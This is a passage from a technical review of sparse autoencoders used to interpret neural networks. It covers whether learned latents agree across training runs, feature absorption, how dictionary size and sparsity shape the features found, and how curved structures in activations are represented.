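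Paulo and Belrose conclude that we should see an SAE's latents as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a universal list of features. They attribute the disagreement between training runs to the loss having many local minima. This differs from the circle example, where every rotated dictionary is equally good, because some runs may end in worse minima than others.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, they argue that a TopK SAE with a small enough error meets the conditions of Hillar and Sommer's theorem, since it uses exactly $k$ latents by design. They tested this on 50,000 artificial samples, each combining three of 16 directions in 8 dimensions. TopK SAEs recovered the true directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs with an L1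 penalty. Unrelated directions are often fairly similar in only 8 dimensions, so 0.63 may not be far above chance.

This is close to the ideal case for the theory. The SAE had the right size and $k$, and with so few possible combinations, 50,000 samples are about what Hillar and Sommer's bound requires for a 95% guarantee. On language-model activations, Song and colleagues report an average similarity of about 0.80 between two TopK runs. Frequent latents again agreed more than rare ones, and dictionaries that agreed more also had more similar descriptions.

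The 0.80 is an average similarity and the 42% is the share of pairs that pass Paulo and Belrose's threshold, so the two can't be compared directly. An average of 0.80 could mean that every pair has a similarity of 0.80, in which case all of them would pass the threshold, or that 80% of pairs have a similarity of 0.95 and the rest 0.20. The studies also used different models, dictionary sizes and layers. Peng and colleagues' figure of 87% agreement between two seeds comes from a dictionary of 4,096 latents, and smaller dictionaries tend to agree more.

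The threshold of 0.7 is also loose, as it was in Peng and colleagues' tests. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have a cosine similarity of around 0.04, so two latents that match at 0.7 almost certainly don't do so by chance, but they may still be different. In the circle example, the two sets of six latents differ by 30 degrees, a similarity of 0.87, so every latent would have a match. The researchers would then report full agreement between dictionaries that split the circle at different places.

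### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how often each latent reappears across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, using a billion tokens of web text for each. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token. For each latent in one dictionary, they calculated the share of the other 95 dictionaries that contained a latent with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7.

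The average was about 0.75. Around 52% of latents were "stable", reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were "unstable", reappearing in at most 5%. The evidence for this layer fits neither a fully fixed dictionary nor a fully arbitrary one.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing unstable ones, even though they removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for their being active less often. Unstable latents mostly responded to surface patterns such as punctuation and word fragments. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatically written descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

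Agreement depended heavily on the type of SAE. The table compares dictionaries with about the same number of active latents. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more than others. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary for several levels of sparsity at once, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
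|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The L1 SAE is the most reproducible and the least accurate. Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement with an L1 penalty than with TopK, while Song and colleagues found the reverse on artificial data. One likely reason is that Song and colleagues could set $k$ to the true number of active directions, which nobody knows for a real network.

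Gerasimov and colleagues then asked whether the unstable latents had anything in common across runs. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their directions in one dictionary worked almost as well on another. The main dimensions of one run's unstable latents also accounted well for the unstable latents of the other runs. The researchers conclude that the runs often learn the same region of activation space but different directions within it.

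However, the region is large. By their measure, the unstable latents spread over the equivalent of about 450 to 500 of the 768 available dimensions (59% to 65%), and the stable latents cover about 80%. Any two regions of that size overlap a great deal, so agreement on such a region is much weaker evidence of a shared unit than agreement on a plane would be.

They also built an artificial example with 80 ordinary directions and 20 directions that all lie in one plane. SAEs found the ordinary directions in nearly every run, but a typical latent for the directions in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. A crowded low-dimensional region can therefore make runs disagree. Rotation within the plane can't fully explain this, because if each run spread 20 latents evenly around the plane, every latent would be within 9 degrees of one from any other run. The learned latents must have bunched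 together or pointed partly out of the plane.

### Noise, free choice or poor training

The disagreement could arise because the unstable latents are noise, free choices of direction within a region that the network really uses, or mistakes that better training would correct.

Pure noise is the least plausible explanation for unstable latents. They are weak individually, but they follow a pattern across runs, and some have accurate descriptions. Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary from the latents that reappeared most often and then trained it further. Some latents moved towards less reproducible directions, so those directions probably help with reconstruction. Accurate descriptions are weak evidence by themselves, though. When the researchers repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the agreement between runs disappeared, but many latents still received good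 descriptions.

Better training helps up to a point. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs for the same number of steps, varying only how many new activations each one saw, and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the share of latents that closely matched the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction came close to the reference's with far less data, so good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE's latents have stabilized.

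More training data may not make every latent stable. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on less data approach those trained on more, but their proof assumes that all the best solutions share one set of latents, which is the point in dispute. They also measure distance from a single reference run, and a second run on 500 million tokens might not match that reference closely either. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%.

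Lower error also doesn't reliably bring more agreement. Among the TopK SAEs on GPT-2, increasing the number of active latents from 32 to 80 raised the variance explained from 86.2% to 90.2%, but also the unstable share from 5.3% to 11.8%. In Nelson and colleagues' experiments on Pythia, the most accurate SAE was the least consistent. If imperfect reconstruction were the only cause of disagreement, we would expect more accurate SAEs to agree more.

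But some of the disagreement is avoidable. A JumpReLU SAE with 93 active latents explained the same 90.2% of the variance as the TopK SAE with 80, and only 3.8% of the JumpReLU latents were unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionary of frequently reappearing latents was also nearly as accurate as an ordinary one. So dictionaries with about the same error can differ greatly in how easy they are to reproduce. This supports the idea that reconstruction error alone doesn't pick out one dictionary, but it also suggests that an additional criterion could settle much of the choice.

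Researchers have proposed several such criteria, including tying each direction to typical examples from the data, putting the latents in a fixed order of importance, and training two SAEs together while penalising differences between them. Song and colleagues object that the last of these reduces the disagreement without addressing its cause. A more general difficulty is that any sufficiently strict rule will produce agreement. Principal component analysis gives the same directions every time we run it on the same data (unless two directions explain equal variance), but this doesn't make those directions the network's units. Using the same seed for every run would also produce perfect agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had initialised every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection from one seed, so good matches between dictionaries for neighbouring layers may partly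 reflect their shared starting point.

The mathematics and repeated training probably pick out part of the dictionary but not all of it. About half of the latents in the GPT-2 experiment are consistent enough across runs that noise and arbitrary choice are poor explanations. The rest include rare latents that need more data, as the improvement with training suggests, and directions that the loss doesn't determine. We can't yet say how many belong to each group, but comparing the losses of many long runs would help. If the runs with the lowest loss agreed more than the others, poor training would be the more likely cause of the disagreement. If equally good runs still disagreed, that would suggest the loss doesn't determine those directions.

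*PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks trained to solve physical equations and reports an average similarity of only about 0.35 between matched latents from different seeds. It concludes that the dictionaries are different but equally valid, and claims that sparse codes are never unique. The theorems show that they can be unique, and the low agreement could just as well come from training runs that found bad solutions. Showing that two dictionaries are equally valid requires comparing how well they perform as well as how much they differ, and *PhysSAE* does not compare their performance.

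Nelson and colleagues go too far in the other direction when they write that two SAEs with different candidate mechanisms can't both be correct. In the circle example, both dictionaries describe every point exactly. They would conflict only if someone claimed that the network itself divides the circle at those particular angles.

### What agreement says about use

Even if every run produced the same dictionary, this would show only that the activations and the training objective determine the latents, not that the network computes with them. In the invented layer with French and code on separate axes, for example, every run would find both axes even if the next layer read only their sum.

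The training objective can produce agreement between runs for reasons unrelated to later layers. Dorrell shows that an optimal latent can't switch on only when another latent is already on. If a network had such a feature, every well-trained SAE would miss it in the same way, so comparing runs would not reveal the mistake.

A network can use a latent's direction even if another SAE training run doesn't find the same latent. If the next layer reads an angle from a plane, it uses the whole plane, and each run's latents capture part of it. Researchers could miss this by comparing latents one at a time. *PhysSAE* found something similar in its physics networks, where the results about which parts matter causally held across differently trained networks, although the latents changed from one SAE to the next.

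*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) pairs latents from dictionaries trained with two different seeds and tests whether deleting one latent has the same effect on the output as deleting the other. In DINOv2, a vision network, a larger share of pairs passed at layer 11 than at layer 6. The paper recommends reporting this share alongside the number of pairs with similar directions, since two latents can point in similar directions without having the same effect. Even a pair that passes shows only that the two dictionaries support the same intervention. A third dictionary might divide the same effect between several latents, each of which could pass the test with its own match in another run.

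## How dictionary size and design change the features found

Two SAEs that differ only in their random seed can learn many different latents. Analysts also deliberately vary the settings, mainly the dictionary size, the number of latents active at once, and the rule for activating a latent. We can partly predict from the training loss how these settings affect the latents.

### Why larger dictionaries learn combinations

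In the coloured shapes example, the sparsity penalty favours nine combined latents over six separate ones, because one latent at strength 1.41 can replace two perpendicular latents at strength 1 and incurs a smaller penalty. Leask and colleagues use this example to explain how a larger dictionary can give sparser descriptions without containing any new information.

Combining properties into one latent reduces the sparsity penalty more as the number of properties grows. If an input has $n$ properties at right angles to each other, each with strength 1, the penalty is $n$ with separate latents and $\sqrt{n}$ with a single latent for the whole combination. But combinations need many more latents. Three properties with ten possible values each need 30 separate latents, with a penalty of 3 per input, or 1,000 combined ones, with a penalty of 1.73. A small dictionary has no room for most of these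 combinations, but more of them fit as it grows.

Sizes between six and nine give odder results. An SAE with eight latents could use three of them for red triangles, red circles and red squares, and the other five for blue, green and the three shapes. Its sparsity penalty would be 1.41 for red inputs and 2 for the rest, an average of 1.80 (leaving out the SAE's constant term). Someone who read this dictionary as a list of the network's features would wrongly conclude that the network has features for blue and green but none for red.

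TopK SAEs don't penalize latent strengths, so the result depends on $k$ instead. With $k = 1$, only the nine combination latents can rebuild every input. With $k = 2$, the six separate latents can too, and both sets have the same loss.

### Splitting and absorption

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when one concept includes another. They looked for latents that respond to a word's first letter, because that letter is easy to check. Most of their dictionaries came from the Gemma Scope collection for Gemma-2-2B.

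Chanin and colleagues found an example of feature splitting in one dictionary, which had two latents for the letter L, one for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and one for tokens that start with a capital. To measure splitting, they trained a classifier on the best latent for a letter and then added the next best. If the classifier improved a lot, they counted the letter as split between the two latents. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same test, and counts a split when the classifier's F1 score (which combines the share of cases it catches with the share of its detections that are correct, and is 1 at best) rises by more than 0.03. Chanin and colleagues don't think such splits are necessarily a problem, since both latents are easy to find and either division could be useful.

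Feature absorption is harder to notice. Another dictionary had a latent that seemed to respond to tokens starting with "s", with an F1 score of 0.81, but it stayed off for "short". A separate latent for "short" activated instead, and its direction included some of the "starts with S" direction.

A toy example shows why SAEs learn this. Suppose one feature occurs in 25% of inputs, and another occurs in 5% of inputs and only when the first is present. Both have strength 1 and their directions are at right angles. If each feature has its own latent, the average sparsity penalty is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. The SAE can lower this by pointing the rarer latent along the sum of the two directions and keeping the common latent off whenever the rarer one is on. The common latent is then on for 20% of inputs at strength 1, and the rarer one for 5% at strength 1.41, for an average penalty of 0.27. Unlike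 the combinations of colours and shapes, this takes no extra latents. When Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on such data, with as many latents as features, it learned this arrangement. When the features occurred independently, it recovered all of them.

They also tested whether the network uses the absorbed part by prompting it to name the first letter of "short" and deleting one latent at a time. Deleting the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the answer. But when they first removed the "starts with S" component from that latent's direction, deleting the latent had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the network uses "starts with S" as a separate part here, and that the "short" latent had absorbed it.

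Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. None of the dictionaries detected first letters as well as a linear classifier trained directly on the activations. A latent can therefore miss cases that are clearly distinguishable in the activations.

### Stitching dictionaries of different sizes

A larger dictionary might capture information that a smaller one lacks, or it might only represent the same information with more latents. Leask and colleagues compared eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, each twice the size of the one before.

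| Latents | Active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The error fell with every doubling, by 18% for the first and 6% for the last.

An SAE's output is a sum over its latents, so an analyst can add a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measure how the reconstruction error changes. Leask and colleagues call this stitching. If the error falls, the latent adds information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the latent duplicates information already in the smaller dictionary. They call it a reconstruction latent, because it can replace one or more similar latents in that dictionary.

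Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so the latents in the larger dictionary were sorted by direction. A latent counted as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Of the larger dictionary's 1,536 latents, 657 (43%) were novel. Differences between training runs can't explain most of this, since 94% of latents had a counterpart in another dictionary of the same size. Adding the novel latents to the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10%, closing about half of the gap in error between the two dictionaries.

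One novel latent responded to the phrase "make sure". The most similar latents in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller SAE's error was 3.29 when this latent was active and 2.70 when it wasn't, while the larger SAE's was 2.52 and 2.23. So the smaller SAE did especially badly on the inputs where the missing latent would have helped.

Leask and colleagues moved gradually from a dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288 by adding the novel latents and then swapping groups of reconstruction latents. Adding latents raised the number active per token, and swapping lowered it on average, because the larger dictionary represented the same information more sparsely. The method also worked on two Gemma Scope dictionaries, but with a threshold of 0.4 instead of 0.7. Leask and colleagues chose both thresholds after exploring the data, so the exact share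 of novel latents depends partly on their judgement.

These results are strong evidence that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete, but they don't show that every dictionary must be. The atomic view also predicts that small dictionaries miss rarer features, so the two sides agree that dictionaries of this size are incomplete.

### Taking latents apart

The evidence against atomicity comes from the reconstruction latents. Some of them resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, as "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square". To test whether larger dictionaries consist of such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained an SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE learned 2,304 directions of its own and rebuilt each original direction from about four of them.

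The meta-SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It split a latent for rugby into parts that included sports, Ireland and words starting with R, and a latent for the Android operating system into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the 49,152 directions. The best four of 2,304 random directions would capture only about 5% of another random direction in a space this size, so the latents clearly share parts. But 45% of the variance remains unexplained, so these parts do not fully account for a latent such as "Einstein".

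Leask and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, describe the parts. They showed it the descriptions of one latent's parts and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong answers were random latents, so a rough match of topic would often have been enough to pick the right one.

The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced each of the meta-SAE's directions with the nearest one from such an SAE and retrained only the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. They conclude that larger dictionaries contain many compositions of latents in smaller ones.

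The meta-SAE had no access to activations or to the network's output, so it could split a direction that the network never splits. Suppose a neuron in a later layer predicts the word "relativity" using only the 45% of the "Einstein" direction that the shared parts leave out. For that neuron, Einstein is one unit, even if the rest of the direction splits into "scientist" and "German". A better test would be to remove the "German" part from the activation and check whether the model gets Einstein's nationality wrong but his profession right. The experiment with "short" was a test of this kind, and the network did use the part that was tested. So at least one latent has a part that affects the network's output, but we don't know how many of the meta-SAE's parts do.

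Leask and colleagues explain the latents of large dictionaries as mixtures of latents from smaller ones. Peng and colleagues did the reverse, treating the latents of their 131,072-latent dictionary as stand-ins for atoms and writing the latents of smaller dictionaries as mixtures of them. For example, one latent in a 4,096-latent dictionary responded to many uses of "transform". They wrote it as a mixture that included larger-dictionary latents for the word itself, the Transformers franchise and electrical transformers.

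Two sets of vectors can each be written in terms of the other. For instance, $(1, 1)$ is the sum of $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, but $(1, 0)$ is also half of $(1, 1)$ plus half of $(1, -1)$. So if we can write one set of latents in terms of another, that is weak evidence about which is more basic.

Peng and colleagues also found some evidence favouring the larger dictionary. If several latents include the same broad concept, their directions should overlap. Among the latents that best matched words beginning with "a" and with particular pairs of letters such as "ap", the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 in a 32,768-latent dictionary to 0.008 in the 131,072-latent one. We would expect this if the shared part had become its own latent. Their larger dictionaries also had more latents active per text, whereas the GPT-2 dictionaries had about 43 active at nearly every size. This might be why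 larger dictionaries looked more atomic in their study and less atomic in the GPT-2 study.

### How freely the parts combine

Peng and colleagues found that about 70% of the latents in a mid-sized dictionary reappeared in every larger one. This finding and Leask and colleagues' results on GPT-2 can both hold, because Peng and colleagues looked for a smaller dictionary's latents in larger ones, while Leask and colleagues looked for a larger dictionary's latents in a smaller one. If a dictionary doubled in size and kept all its latents, up to half of the latents in the new dictionary would still be novel.

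The main disagreement is about combinations such as "blue square". Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem would rule them out if the data met its richness condition, because no exact dictionary could then use fewer parts per input than the atomic one. The coloured shapes don't meet that condition, so the nine-latent dictionary can use one part where the six-latent dictionary uses two. Some pairs of atoms, such as "red" and "blue", never occur together. The strengths also don't vary, since every red triangle contains "red" and "triangle" at strength 1 each.

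The fixed strengths do most of the damage. They don't even determine the directions of the six separate latents. Take any vector $u$, add it to all three colour directions and subtract it from all three shape directions. Every input is still the sum of a colour and a shape:

$$(\text{red} + u) + (\text{triangle} - u) = \text{red} + \text{triangle}$$

If the strengths varied freely, this ambiguity would disappear, even though red and blue would still never occur together. Red triangles would fill one plane and red circles another, so the argument about trees, sidewalks and cars would apply. An exact dictionary that uses two latents at a time and lets us read the strengths back would need a latent for "red", along the line where the planes meet. So the richness condition is sufficient but not necessary here. The recovery principle, which covers approximate dictionaries, also seems to apply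 when colours exclude each other, as long as strengths vary.

Small variations in feature strength may not stop an SAE from merging two features into one latent, because SAEs only approximate the activations. Suppose an input has "red" at strength 1.2 and "triangle" at 0.8. A single "red triangle" latent can reconstruct this with a squared error of 0.08, about 4% of the total squared length of 2.08. SAEs on GPT-2 leave roughly 11% of the variance unexplained, so the sparsity gained by using one latent instead of two might outweigh this error in training.

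The dispute therefore depends on how much real combinations vary, both in which parts occur together and in how strong each part is. "Tennis" and "England" often appear without each other, and a text can be mostly about one and only slightly about the other. Mentions of Einstein probably involve science, Germany and fame in much the same proportions each time. A dictionary might give tennis and England their own latents but treat Einstein as a single unit. We would learn more from measuring how much the strengths of co-occurring parts vary in a language model than from comparing dictionary sizes again.

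### Setting the sparsity wrongly

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that the number of active latents has a correct value, and that setting it too low damages the whole dictionary. Researchers often treat this number as a free choice between accuracy and sparsity.

In one experiment, SAEs with 5, 11 or 18 active latents were trained on artificial data made from 50 features at right angles, with 11 active on average. The SAE with 11 active latents recovered the features. With 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and with 18, many latents were correct but others were mixtures. Choosing by error alone would have meant picking the wrong dictionary, because with both limited to 5 active latents, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73 and the true dictionary had an error of 4.88.

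The mixtures lower the error because some features tend to occur together. If dogs often appear with leashes and the SAE can't use a separate "leash" latent on each such input, adding a little "leash" to the "dog" direction reduces the error on average. For features that seldom occur together, the SAE adds a negative amount instead. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative Harry Potter component.

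Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when an SAE's limit on active features is too low, the true dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it. In a smaller example with 2 features active on average, they started an SAE at the true dictionary with a limit of 1.8, and its learned features drifted into mixtures of the true ones. Raising the limit to the correct value later in training didn't fully repair an SAE that started with too low a limit, but lowering it worked for one that started with too high a limit.

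One suggested way to find the correct number of active latents per token in a real network is to measure the average overlap between the latents' directions, since mixtures that share a component overlap more. In artificial data, the overlap was smallest at the correct number. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when fewer than about 200 latents were active per token. Small groups of latents also classified text best when around 200 were active. Public dictionaries commonly have fewer than 100 active per token.

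This is good evidence that many dictionaries are too sparse for the classification tasks people use to test them, but weaker evidence that each network has one correct number of active latents. The artificial data had a correct number because the researchers built it in. In one Gemma layer, the overlap was almost flat over a wide range, and a limit of 750 active latents seemed too high for some latents and too low for others. People also chose the concepts in the classification tasks, so the best setting for those tasks might not be the one that best matches the network. Using more active latents doesn't improve every measure either, since training runs on GPT-2 agreed less as the number rose.

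Making an SAE sparser may not produce finer parts either. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the share of total latent strength on each input that came from the most dominant latents. For GPT-2 small, this share was higher in sparser SAEs in 17 of 18 combinations of dictionary size and design. They suggest that a tighter sparsity limit might mostly suppress weak latents instead of splitting strong ones. They also found that the dominant latents were harder to interpret than others.

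### Nested dictionaries

If larger dictionaries lose broad concepts, one remedy is to change the loss so that they have to keep them. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and train several dictionaries at once, each containing the smaller ones like a Russian doll. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone, the main part of the loss is

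$$L = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of sizes. The first few latents have to describe the input without help from later ones, so they can't leave "starts with S" to a latent for "short" that comes much later in the order.

Bussmann and colleagues first showed the problem in a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. On artificial data with parent and child features, an ordinary SAE absorbed the parents, while a nested SAE recovered both almost exactly. On Gemma-2-2B, nested SAEs had less absorption and less overlap between latents, and were better at detecting and removing concepts, but their reconstruction error was slightly higher.

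In the coloured-shapes example, nesting favours separate latents for colour and shape only if the smallest dictionary is too small to hold every combination. Suppose it has six latents and an input can use two. Latents for the three colours and three shapes can rebuild all nine inputs, while latents for any six of the nine combinations would leave three inputs badly described. With nine or more latents, this pressure disappears. Bussmann and colleagues either fix the sizes in advance or draw them at random during training, so the analyst still chooses the sizes or the distribution they come from.

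*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee the same useful latents across training runs or sparsity levels. Peng and colleagues think hierarchy needs less special treatment, because an ordinary SAE that is large enough and has enough active latents should recover both broad and narrow concepts. If they are right, the advantage of nesting should shrink as ordinary dictionaries grow and their sparsity limits loosen.

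### What each design assumes about the activations

SAEs also differ in the rule that determines which latents switch on. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show that each rule limits the sets of activations a latent can respond to. An SAE can give a concept its own latent only if the concept's activations form a set that the SAE's rule allows.

A ReLU or JumpReLU latent switches on when a weighted sum of the activation's components passes a threshold, so it responds to everything on one side of a flat boundary. Both designs assume that a flat boundary can separate each concept from all the others, a property called linear separability. In a TopK SAE, a latent is active only if its value is also among the k largest, so its region depends on the other latents and can consist of several pieces. Hindupur and colleagues call TopK's assumption angular separability,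 meaning that activations for different concepts point in different ranges of directions.

A TopK latent can isolate some features that a ReLU latent cannot. Suppose that texts about cold, mild and hot weather have activations at $(-1, 1)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a straight line, and mild lies halfway between the other two, so any ReLU latent active on mild is also active on cold or hot. A TopK SAE with $k = 1$ and one latent pointing at each position activates only the matching latent for each text. With $k = 2$, a hot input also activates the mild latent, because the weighted sums are 1.41 for the hot latent, 1 for mild and 0 for cold.

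The fixed $k$ is also a problem because concepts may differ in how many directions they need. Some may need only one, while others, like the weekday loop, spread over a plane and need at least two. TopK uses the same number of latents for every input, so it suits networks whose concepts all have the same number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU can use more latents for some concepts than for others, but they need concepts that a flat boundary can separate.

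Hindupur and colleagues tested how an SAE's design affects the concepts it finds, using artificial data, real activations in a partly controlled setting, and large natural datasets. They varied whether flat boundaries could separate the concepts and whether all concepts had the same number of dimensions. They report that SAEs systematically missed concepts that broke the assumptions built into their design. SpaDE, an SAE they designed to allow for both kinds of variation, found concepts that the others had missed. They conclude that no design is best for every network, and that an SAE "determines what can be seen at all".

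That conclusion goes a little too far, because a group of latents can pick out a concept that no single latent can. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, work out when this is possible for ReLU SAEs. A group of latents that are all on together can identify a concept exactly if no other activations lie inside, or come arbitrarily close to, a rubber sheet stretched tightly around the concept's activations. In the weather example, two latents are enough, one that is on for cold and mild and another that is on for mild and hot. Both are on only when the weather is mild, but someone who labelled the latents one at a time would find no latent for mild weather.

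Zhang and colleagues show that such groups can exist, but not that training finds them. They also warn that some narrow concepts can't be separated from the rest of a broader one, however many ReLU latents the dictionary has. A dictionary of a different design might separate them.

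## What dictionaries do to curved structures, and whether larger units remove the choice

A latent has only one direction, so a single latent can't trace a curve. A group of latents can do so in several ways, some of which a person reading the latents one at a time would never notice. One remedy is to build dictionaries from larger units, such as planes or surfaces. If these matched the network's own shapes, the analyst might have nothing left to choose.

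### Three ways to build a curve from straight directions

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which latents can represent a curve:

- In compact capture, a small group of latents spans the subspace that contains the curve. The same group is active everywhere on it, and the strengths work like coordinates.
- In shattering, each latent is active on its own short stretch. Moving along the curve switches one latent off and the next one on.
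- In dilution, several latents are active at each point and their stretches overlap, but no small group can rebuild the whole curve.

Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling. The number of latents needed for capture depends on the number of dimensions in the subspace, while the number needed for tiling grows with the length of the curve. Goodfire, where many of these researchers work, gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B in its plain-language article *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* One latent, labelled "Cold weather and its effects", is active at one end of a temperature curve, and another, for extreme heat, at the other end. Both labels are reasonable, but neither mentions a temperature scale.

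Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture is possible under four conditions:

- The curve lies in a flat subspace of $k$ dimensions.
- The dictionary contains $k$ directions that span exactly this subspace.
- The dictionary meets Donoho and Elad's condition for sums of $k$ directions, so its largest overlap is below $1/(2k-1)$.
- The SAE rebuilds every point on the curve with a small error.

Those $k$ latents alone can then reconstruct every point, with an error at most a constant multiple of the SAE's. The limit on overlap is 1/3 for a circle in two dimensions and 1/11 for a curve in six dimensions, such as the character-count curve. A single pair of latents anywhere in the dictionary that exceeds this limit breaks the condition.

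The proof uses an idealised encoder that picks latents from the trained dictionary one at a time and can give them negative strengths. Most SAEs allow only non-negative strengths, so under these conditions they cannot capture a circle around the origin. Two directions with non-negative strengths reach only part of the plane, so the SAE needs at least three. But any three directions in a plane include two with an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.5, which is above the limit.

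The theorem also assumes that the dictionary contains the right directions, which is most of what we want to find out. Shi and colleagues note that the plots of curves from one layer of Llama are a reason to look for manifolds, but don't show that the dictionaries for that layer meet the theorem's conditions.

### Artificial shapes and Llama 3.1

To see when capture happens, Bhalla and colleagues built 48 artificial shapes, six versions each of circles, spheres, doughnut surfaces, Möbius strips, rolled-up sheets, helices, disks and line segments. Each shape had its own subspace in a 128-dimensional space, and each activation was the sum of points on four randomly chosen shapes. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million of these activations, varying the number of active latents from 3 to 25, and measured how well a few latents could rebuild each shape.

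Capture was best with about four active latents. With fewer, unrelated shapes shared latents, and with more, many redundant latents were active at each point. It is odd that four worked best, because each shape occupies one to four dimensions, so four shapes need about ten on average, and four latents can't span them all at once. The latents' joint activity separated the shapes most cleanly with about 8 to 16 active latents, which is closer to what we would expect. By either measure, the best setting depends on how many shapes are active and how many dimensions they have, and nobody knows either number for a language model.

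The researchers then trained five SAE designs (L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. They tested them on concepts that vary continuously or in a cycle, such as temperature, age, colour and the days of the week. For each concept, they picked latents one at a time, always adding the one that explained the most remaining variance. The total variance explained levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the number of dimensions the curve occupies. So the SAEs preserved the curves but spread them over many partly redundant latents, which is dilution. This result is an average over concepts and designs, so one design may have done much better than another.

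More surprisingly, in prompts containing a year, such as "The date is 1987", most of the SAEs had some latents for the decade and others for the last digit. A last-digit latent isn't a local tile, because it can be active for 1977 and 1987 but not for the years between. Llama 3.1 splits 1987 into the tokens "198" and "7", and the researchers recorded activations at the last token, so such a latent may simply respond to the token "7". The decade and digit latents could be a clumsy description of one curve for years, or a good description of two separate properties.

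Individual latents differed a lot between designs, as they do between seeds. But in a comparison of only the activations on one curve, positions along it matched closely across designs. The researchers conclude that SAEs share the geometry but not the latents. Some of this agreement is automatic, though, because any SAE that reconstructs activations accurately must preserve the shape they form.

### Grouping latents by when they are active

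If an SAE has cut a curve into pieces, we might recover it by finding the latents that belong together. Counting how often two latents are active at once is unreliable, because latents for "Tuesday" and "meeting" may often occur together without describing the same thing. Bhalla and colleagues instead use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let $s_i$ be $+1$ if latent $i$ is on and $-1$ if it is off. The model gives each pattern of on and off latents a probability

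$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is on in general. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly latents $i$ and $j$ go together given the states of all the others, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent given those states. If two latents had a coupling of $-1$ and nothing else affected them, they would be in opposite states $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as often as in the same state.

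Couplings within a group are mostly positive under capture, because the latents are active together, and mostly negative under shattering, because each latent is on only when its neighbours are off. Dilution gives a mixture of signs. The method groups strongly coupled latents regardless of sign, then keeps the groups whose activity varies mainly along a few dimensions.

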